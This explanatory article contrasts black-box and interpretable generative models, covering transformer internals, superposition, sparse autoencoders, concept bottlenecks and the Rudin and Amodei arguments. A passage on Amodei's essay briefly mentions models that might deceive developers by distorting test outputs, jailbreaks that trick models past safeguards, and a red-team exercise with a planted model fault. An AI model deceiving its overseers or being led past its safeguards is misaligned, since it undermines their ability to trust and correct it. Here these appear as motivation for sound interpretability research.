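# Black-box and glass-box generative models: what making their internals understandable gains, and what it costs in accuracy and privacy

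## What makes a generative model a black box or a glass box

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new text, images, code or other content. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Developers choose how the model learns, but what it learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. A glass box is a model whose computation they can both inspect and understand.

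The distinction matters most where someone may need to challenge an output. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) gives bail decisions, benefit assessments and medical triage as examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on interpreting neural networks, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. People disagree about whether and how to close this gap, partly because attempts to do so can reduce accuracy or expose private data.

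### How a language model produces a word

A language model repeatedly takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because it is small by current standards. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) documents a complete rebuild of its smallest version.

A fixed routine first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The program looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 768 numbers. This list is the starting point for the token's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a particular input.

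The list then passes through 12 layers. Each layer performs two computations and adds both results to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" a little way back. A feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

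$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state after that layer.

What each layer adds depends on the weights, the numbers set during training. The smallest GPT-2 has 124,439,808 of them. They start as random values clustered around zero, and training repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and every input, while the hidden states change with each input.

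After the last layer, the program multiplies the final hidden state by one more table of weights and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) uses the standard name for these scores, logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on the" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "stove", "table" and "moon", with logits of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 66.5, 24.5 and 9 percent. The program draws one token from this distribution, which is the last step that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The program then appends the token to the text and repeats the whole procedure. A long answer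 takes many hundreds of these rounds. A chatbot also needs further training before its continuations read like replies.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

Every step above is ordinary arithmetic that someone with the weights could do on paper, given enough time. But training changes each weight to improve the predictions, and nothing in that process ties a number to an idea that a person would recognise.

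Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line. These findings suggested that neurons might be labelled by what they track. Later studies found that many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, so someone who sees such a neuron become active cannot tell which concept activated it.

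The best-known explanation for this mixing is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. GPT-2's 768 numbers could then represent thousands of features, and each number would help represent many of them. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large language models, citing a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to mix concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Much current work tries to undo the mixing, for instance with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features. Some features may also match no human category and therefore have no existing label.

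*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) illustrates what inspecting a model's weights can reveal. It examines gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, by computing the main directions along which a table of those weights varies and listing the tokens that score highest on each. One list consists of punctuation marks and words like "in", "and" and "the". Another is mostly single capital letters. A third contains "Colours", "Dressing", "Batteries", "Ages", "Arms", "Spill" and "Bench", which have no obvious connection beyond starting with a capital letter.

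### Secrecy and complexity

A person may be unable to follow a model because its owner withholds it or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Jenna Burrell drew this distinction in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) and added a third obstacle, that most people have no training in reading code. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but doesn't make the model any simpler.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a black box almost entirely because of its complexity. Anyone may download it and run it on a single large graphics processor. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights, 36 layers, a hidden state of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. About 5.1 billion weights take part in producing any one token, far more than a person could trace. OpenAI also keeps the training data partly secret, describing it only as trillions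 of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

German credit scoring shows the reverse. SCHUFA is a credit bureau whose scores help to decide who gets a loan or a phone contract. On 28 January 2014, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on how much SCHUFA must tell people about those scores (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014). The court ruled against a woman whose car financing had at first fallen through after SCHUFA supplied incorrect information. According to the law firm Hunton, the court reasoned that people have a right to know which facts about them go into the score, but the bureau may keep secret the formula that weighs those facts.

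Such a formula need not be complicated. SCHUFA says it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting for scoring. Boosting adds up the results of many decision trees and is hard to follow. Logistic regression is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, and a customer who had the weights could check it with a calculator. When a bureau withholds those weights, the model is a black box to the customer, even though a single page listing them would make it understandable.

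In March 2026 SCHUFA largely disclosed how it calculates its credit score. The new score is the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported that consumers would be able to calculate it themselves. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted it. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a consumer whose rating dropped to "good" without any change in their finances that they could identify, and who found the drop neither transparent nor justified. A published points table lets people check the calculation, but it doesn't explain why each criterion earns the points it does.

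These cases help to keep apart four things that people often lump together as "transparency".

- **Disclosure** is publishing facts about a model, whether or not anyone understands its computation. SCHUFA's points table and OpenAI's model card are both disclosures.
- **Access to internals** means that someone outside the developer can examine the weights and hidden states directly. OpenAI gave everyone this access to gpt-oss-120b. A developer can also give it to a single auditor and publish nothing.
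- **Interpretability** is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its outputs. No licence or law can simply grant it, because for a large model the understanding does not yet exist.
- **Explanation** is an account of why a model produced a given output. The 2014 ruling left SCHUFA's customers with a thin one, the list of facts that counted, and without the formula. A chatbot will also write an explanation of its own answer on request, and that text may have little to do with the computation behind the answer.

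### Accuracy and privacy

Accuracy is fairly easy to define for a credit score, since most of the people it rates as safe should repay. A program that writes text often has no single right answer, so researchers use two kinds of measure.

Prediction loss comes straight from the probabilities. The researcher takes text that the model did not see in training, notes the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all $N$ tokens:

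$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

A lower loss is better. In the kettle example, the loss is about 0.41 if the next word is "stove" and 2.41 if it is "moon". A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

The other measure is a benchmark score, usually the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions. The GPT-2 rebuild reports both a loss on held-out text and a score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage.

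A model's accuracy score varies with the test, the reasoning setting and the language. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 90 percent on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 14.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, both without outside tools. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the same weights scored 50.4 percent at the lowest reasoning setting and 92.5 percent at the highest, where the model writes a longer reasoning trace (the intermediate text before its final answer). On professionally translated exam questions, it scored 85.9 percent in Spanish and 62.4 percent in Yoruba. Anyone who claims that a readable model is "less accurate" therefore has to specify the measure and the size of the difference.

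Privacy concerns both the people who wrote the training text or are described in it and the people who type prompts. Most of the people in the first group never agreed to the text's use, and a model may repeat some of it or reveal that a certain record was in the training data. Users may paste in a medical letter or a contract, which the provider's computers process and may store. The hidden states computed from a prompt can also carry its contents.

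If a developer publishes a model's weights, a clinic can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' details elsewhere. OpenAI mentions global health as a field where open models may be useful because privacy constraints can be important there. But publishing the weights can also harm the people whose data was used in training, because anyone can search the model for what it has memorised, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are out.

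### Why "glass box" is a matter of degree

The standard example of a glass box is a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. In a tree for loans, the first question might be whether the applicant earns more than a certain amount, and the next whether they have missed a payment in the past year. With five questions on each path, the tree has at most 32 endpoints and fits on a page. An applicant's path through the tree is the complete reason for the decision.

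Decision trees become unwieldy when an output depends on many inputs together. *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (Gan, Poggio and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple task, deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even or an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit changes the answer, so a tree has to check every digit on every path. For a string of $n$ digits it needs at least $2^n$ endpoints, which is more than a million for twenty digits. The paper also proves that a small tree can do the task if it writes down a running result after each digit and reads it back, much as a language model reads back its own text. This shows that such a tree exists, but leaves open whether training would find it.

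Gan and colleagues then trained trees to write using TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Eldan and Li (2023) built the collection because models with around 125 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. The trees, which had about 300,000 nodes in total, received 100 story openings of fewer than six words. They added 20 words to each, and GPT-4 graded the results. For grammar, the trees scored 7.85 and a neural network with 33 million weights scored 7.80. For plot, the trees scored 5.39, the network 7.65 and GPT-4 itself 8.24. Gan and colleagues call their results comparable to GPT-4's, which is generous given these scores, but they acknowledge elsewhere that trees do not yet match large language models.

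Reaching even this modest fluency meant losing much of what makes a tree readable. The model is a large ensemble of trees, and its nodes no longer test income or missed payments. The program turns each word into 100 numbers and averages them across words, giving recent words more weight. Each node then tests whether one of those averages exceeds a threshold. Gan and colleagues can still show which word matters most at a node, which is more than most neural networks offer.

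For a loan decision, designers can choose between a black box and a decision tree that works about as well, but they have no such choice for open-ended text. "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," as Leonelli puts it. Designers can still make parts of a generative model easier to read, for example by routing its predictions through a layer of named concepts (a concept bottleneck) or by forcing most of its connections to zero so that fewer remain to trace. How close the result comes to a glass box depends on how much of the computation happens in those parts and on who is reading.

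Researchers and policymakers hold three broad views about what to do about black-box models. The first is to build models that people can understand from the start, or at least to make the parts that do the consequential reasoning understandable. The second is to train the most capable model possible and then develop methods to explain it. The third is to leave the internals unexplained and rely on testing the model's behavior and publishing facts about how its developer made it.

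## The case for building models that can be read from the start

Explaining a black box after training requires a separate account of how it works, which can be wrong. Supporters of readable models would rather design the model so that its own computation serves as the explanation. Their best-known argument is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote about uses such as bail, parole and medical care, where a bad prediction can deprive someone of their freedom or harm their health.

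### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of what a black box does. If it matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. So a simpler copy must be wrong in some cases. In Rudin's example, a copy agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

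A copy that gives the same answers as the original model may still reach them in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history, which most such tools use, correlate with race in the data, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear copy could therefore pick up race even if COMPAS did not use it beyond those correlations.

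The argument is strongest against explanations that claim to imitate a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", can be true of a model without copying it. Rudin replies that such statements don't help people combine a score with facts the model lacks. For instance, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. In a readable model, they could see the omission at once.

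None of this would persuade a court if readable models made many more mistakes. Rudin's answer is that in high-stakes uses they often don't. An algorithm called CORELS produced a complete model of rearrest with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

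$$\frac{\text{training errors}}{\text{training examples}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This kind of search is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build. She also notes that COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it, since its documentation describes something fairly simple. In that case it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, as was true of SCHUFA's old formula.

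Readable models have also been about as accurate as black boxes in credit scoring. In 2018 the American scoring company FICO and its partners ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model on the contest data. An eight-layer neural network got 72.2 percent of unseen cases right, boosted trees 72.3 percent, logistic regression 73.1 percent and a readable two-layer additive model 73.8 percent. Each figure has an uncertainty of two points or more, so the differences are too small to rank the models. A decision tree with seven endpoints, which a computer found in 8.1 seconds, got about 72 percent.

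Readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can spot errors in its data. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records that went back to the nineteenth century. When the data was left unchanged, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

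Rudin suggests two policies on this basis. The stricter one would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would let organisations use a black box but require them to report how accurate the readable alternatives were, so they would at least have to try some.

### Why a simple model so often exists

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain how three rules can match a tool with 130 inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman had noticed that many data sets admit a large number of quite different models with almost the same accuracy. In 2001 he named this effect after a Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crime differently.

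Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered, $\hat{L}$ is the loss on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model has a loss of 0.50 and the margin is 0.01, the set contains every model with a loss of 0.51 or less.

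A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one near it, whose outputs differ from its own by no more than a distance $\delta$. This is often reasonable, since a shallow decision tree can usually come close to a deeper one. If we fill the set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as will fit, each centred on a good model, then every ball contains at least one simple model. The set therefore has at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

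Semenova and colleagues also quantify the idea in a simplified case, where the simple models are a random sample of the complicated ones. With 100,000 complicated models of which 1 percent are good, 526 simple models are enough to give a 99 percent probability that the best simple model comes close to the best of all. If only 0.1 percent are good, the number needed rises to 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random.

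Rudin and colleagues argue that the set of near-best models is large because of noise, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Two people with identical credit histories may differ in whether they repay, perhaps because one falls ill. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample of data to another, so a complicated model that fits one sample closely does worse on the next. An analyst who notices this moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction perform close to the best.

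Some of the support comes from outside Rudin's circle. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls an exchange between Breiman, who believed that accurate models generally had to be complex, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin argues it has turned out to be the norm for noisy data.

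The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. Rudin and colleagues measured how much each FICO model relied on a variable by scrambling that variable's values. When they scrambled the share of available credit that a borrower was using, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23 percent, but the two-layer additive model's loss didn't change. Both models predicted defaults about equally well. An applicant could read either model to see how it works, but would be mistaken to treat the variables it relies on as the real causes of default.

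### Whether the argument carries over to text

The accuracy comparisons above all come from classifiers on tabular data, where each column has a meaning and the answer is usually yes or no. Text has no such columns, and a language model must produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Rudin limits her claim accordingly in her 2025 essay, where she classes language and computer vision as "non-noisy" problems, in which complicated neural networks dominate and the Rashomon effect may be weaker. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a model that fits the training labels closely is learning a real pattern. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be very small when a complicated function produced the labels without noise.

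In Rudin's account, noise favours simple models by making complicated ones overfit. Next-token prediction is noisy, since "She put the kettle on the" has several sensible continuations. But developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, and with that much text a complicated model can learn the probabilities of the different continuations instead of memorising one. This noise therefore gives little reason to expect a simple model to do as well.

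*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also suggests a simple test, which is to run many different types of algorithm on the same data, because similar results tend to indicate a large Rashomon set. Few people have tried this with text. The decision trees that Gan and colleagues trained on children's stories matched a small neural network on grammar but fell well behind it on plot. This is one comparison on an easy collection of stories, but it suggests that a small, fully readable model for open-ended text is unlikely. Rudin and colleagues would in any case exempt uses where nobody has a practical way to build a readable model, which probably include general-purpose chatbots.

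A weaker version of the argument is more likely to be true. Many neural networks may perform equally well, and some of them may contain a readable stage. Rudin's group has built image classifiers on this principle. Their network for recognising birds compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her group derived them from. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into a form the network can compare, are still as hard to follow as they were in the black boxes.

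### Routing predictions through named concepts

For text, the closest counterpart is the concept bottleneck. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the idea to a classifier that Koh and colleagues published in 2020. Suppose it has to identify birds. A first network reads the photograph and gives a value to each concept on a fixed list, such as "yellow breast" or "hooked beak". A second function then predicts the species from those values alone:

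$$\text{input } x \;\rightarrow\; \text{concepts } c \;\rightarrow\; \text{label } y$$

The training examples need labels for both the concepts and the species. One loss penalises wrong concept values and another penalises wrong species. If the model predicts the species using a weighted sum of the concept values, anyone can check that final step much as they would check a published credit score.

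No fixed list could cover everything that matters in a piece of text. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues therefore adapted the design for generative models by adding an unknown channel, $u$, which carries whatever the named concepts miss:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; (c, u) \;\rightarrow\; y$$

Without a constraint, the model could send all information through the unknown channel and leave the named concepts unused. An extra loss discourages the unknown channel from duplicating the named concepts by pushing the directions that represent unknown information towards right angles with those that represent the concepts.

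The additive form makes the last step exact. If the final hidden state is a sum of pieces, one for each concept and others for the rest, the program can multiply each piece separately by a token's row of weights, and the results still add up to that token's score. For token $y$ this gives

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \upsilon(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is what concept $c$ adds to the score, $\upsilon(y)$ is what the unknown channel adds, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder. Madsen and colleagues state the general formula with a single residual for everything that no concept accounts for.

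They work at Guide Labs, which used this approach to build a language model called Steerling-8B. To get concept labels for training, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label the rest of the text. In their own checks, they counted a label as successful if a judge rated its relevance at least 2 out of 5, which meant the concept was at least minimally present. The judge was usually a language model. Human ratings on matched samples were about 0.4 points higher.

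The kettle sentence shows how the sum works. The total scores below are the same as before, but their split among concepts is invented. For simplicity, the remainder includes the unknown channel.

| Next word | "Kitchen" | "Heat" | "Storytelling" | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| table | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| moon | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

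The odds of "stove" against "table" depend only on the difference between their scores, so they start at $e^{3-2}$, or about 2.7 to 1. Setting "heat" to zero lowers the score of "stove" to 2.1 and that of "table" to 1.9, and leaves "moon" at 1.0. The odds drop to $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2 to 1. The probability of "stove" falls from 66.5 to 46.5 percent, and that of "table" rises from 24.5 to 38.1 percent. A reader could have calculated these changes in advance from the table of terms, because the model uses the same terms to compute its scores. Rudin's complaint about copies therefore doesn't apply, at least for this step.

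The calculation covers only one token. If the program draws "table" instead of "stove", the rest of the story will start from a different word, and the calculation does not show how it will continue. The sum would still be exact if the remainder supplied 2.9 of the 3 points for "stove", but then the named concepts would explain hardly anything. To guard against this, Madsen and colleagues penalise the remainder during training and treat the share of the prediction that the concepts cover as a figure to report.

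### What the concepts leave unexplained

The sum is exact only from the concept values to the scores. It doesn't show why "heat" was active, because the layers that computed that value from the text are still a large neural network with the usual attention and feed-forward steps. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable to humans. Weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to simplify those layers by forcing most connections to zero during training.

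This limit matters more in some uses than in others. A teacher who wants a story without references to violence may only need a "violence" concept that works when turned down. But a benefit claimant whose file scores high on "unreliable" needs to know what in the file produced that score, which the bottleneck doesn't show.

A concept may also encode more than its name suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage. The prediction loss rewards any information that helps predict the next token, whichever concept encodes it. Madsen and colleagues imagine a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Setting it to zero would change the scores by exactly the amount in the table, but a reader who attributed the whole change to sports would be wrong. Rudin's objection then applies to the label, which describes a number only approximately and can mislead when it does not match what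 the number encodes.

Designers can make leakage harder. Madsen and colleagues use losses that keep each concept's value close to its labels in the training text and encourage the components to be independent. The unknown channel also helps, because the model can put useful unnamed information there instead of in the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues also propose checking whether people can recognise a concept from the words that characterise it.

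These measures should reduce leakage, but they can't rule it out. Training balances the penalties against predictive accuracy, so hidden information can remain if it improves predictions enough to outweigh a small penalty. Two directions at right angles can still carry related information, just as height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes but tend to rise together. And if the training labels are imprecise, a concept can match them closely without representing exactly what its name suggests. Even so, naming a concept gives critics a specific claim to test. They can collect passages that mention sport equally often but differ in gender, and check whether the value of "sports" changes.

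Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations but thinks language models are here to stay. He therefore proposes keeping the language model and moving the consequential reasoning from it to a Bayesian network, a readable diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities.

For a benefit claim, experts would decide in advance how employment, income, residency and contributions affect eligibility. A language model would read the claim and propose a value for each variable. The Bayesian network would check whether the values fit together, send queries back if they didn't, and calculate the probability that the person is eligible. A language model would then put the result into words. A claimant could challenge a particular link in the diagram, which a list of concept scores doesn't allow.

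This design is still conceptual. It relies on a language model to translate ordinary language into the network's variables, a step Leonelli describes as the design's most technically uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the Bayesian network will calculate eligibility from the wrong income, even though its calculation is open to inspection.

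## The case for explaining capable models after they are trained

Even Leonelli's design needs a language model to read the payslip, and nobody knows how to build one that is both good at the job and understandable throughout. People who favour explaining models after training start from this fact. Developers get capable models through training, which sets billions of weights, so anyone who wants to understand those models has to study them as they are. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, compares this to biology. His team looks for parts of a model that become active in a certain context, guesses what they do, and switches them off to see whether the behaviour stops.

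### Amodei's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that generative models are "grown more than they are built". A programmer wrote the code that lets a delivery app's customers tip the driver, but nobody can say precisely why a chatbot uses one word rather than another when it summarises a financial document.

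Amodei traces several dangers to our ignorance of how models work internally. Developers worry that a model might deceive them, but ordinary tests rely on the model's outputs, which a deceptive model would distort. He likens this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trying them. Researchers who could see inside the model might be able to block them systematically. His other example is mortgage lending, where opaque models are kept out because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. This example supports his case least, since readable models already do well on credit data.

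Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models. Developers would scan a model for a wide range of faults, train it further to correct them, and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on getting there within five to ten years, but he also thought that extremely powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei asks other companies to spend more on the research and governments to make developers disclose their safety practices. For now, he opposes a legal duty to scan models because nobody could yet say what such a law should require. He also wants export controls on chips for China, partly to give the research more time. In June 2026, Eric Horvitz and Robert West also called for understanding existing models.

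Amodei openly states that he has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to sell explainable decisions to industries that need them. His essay is stronger on why a scan is needed than on how to do one. In the one practical trial he describes, a "red team" planted a fault in a model and several "blue teams" looked for it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively, but we can't tell from this whether they would have failed without the tools.

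### Why single neurons seem to mix meanings

Studying a network one neuron at a time partly worked in image models. Amodei recalls a neuron that detected cars by combining the activity of wheel detectors lower in the picture with other visual signals. When he and Olah turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons with a similarly clear role, but the vast majority responded to a mix of different words and concepts.

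A small example shows how superposition could produce this mixing. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the model needs three concepts, "river", "money" and "music". It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{river} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{money} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{music} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later layer computes how active a concept is by multiplying the hidden state by that concept's direction, number by number, then adding the results and treating a negative sum as zero. If a passage is only about money, the hidden state is (−0.5, 0.87). The sum for "money" is then 1, and the sums for the other two concepts are each −0.5, which counts as zero. Here, two numbers represent three concepts without any error.

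Superposition fails when concepts occur together. A passage about both a river and money is represented by the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each concept is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Text meets this condition because a typical sentence involves very few of the concepts a model could represent.

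The first number rises for "river" and falls for both "money" and "music". The second rises for "money" and falls for "music". Neither number alone represents one concept, although the model distinguishes the concepts quite well. If models work this way, researchers should look for directions, or features, rather than single neurons.

Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, a hypothesis about its cause. The discussion around the post illustrates another possibility with a gauge that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the gauge measures two unrelated things.

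### Pulling the features apart

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to recover them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

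$W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are the autoencoder's own weights. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild the hidden state from thousands of slightly active features that nobody could interpret. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. A high value leaves only a few features to interpret for each token but loses more detail. The researcher also has to limit the length of the directions in $W_d$. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction long.

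In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic later found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to Amodei, one of them represents literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another represents musical genres that express discontent. He believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3 percent of them.

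The autoencoder produces features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask what they have in common. With millions of features, they leave this step to another language model. They can then test the label by having a model that hasn't seen those passages use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and comparing the predictions with the real values. They can also increase the feature's activity and see what the original model writes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the resulting chatbot brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

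Labels based on the strongest examples can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but such a feature might activate on any vaguely religious or awestruck text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. Good average scores are also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, because sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can get similar scores, perhaps by picking up structure in the text.

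### Tracing one answer

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method that links features into an attribution graph to trace how a model got from the question to the answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features. The features can therefore stand in for the layer's computation as well as describe its result.

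The researchers run the original model on one prompt and record where attention moved information. They keep that pattern fixed and replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features. The influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the earlier feature was and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. These products add up to the later feature's input, along with a few constants. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce enters the graph as a separate error node, which keeps the final output the same as the original model's. The complete graph is far too big to read, so a program removes the links that matter least to the answer. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

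In one published trace, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly completes it with "Austin". The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas, although "Texas" is not in the prompt. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these raise the score of "Austin". The trace also shows a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine a two-step inference with something closer to a memorised association.

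The researchers tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features are labeled correctly for this prompt. It is much better evidence than the graph alone, since a graph drawn from the replacement model could show a route that the original doesn't use.

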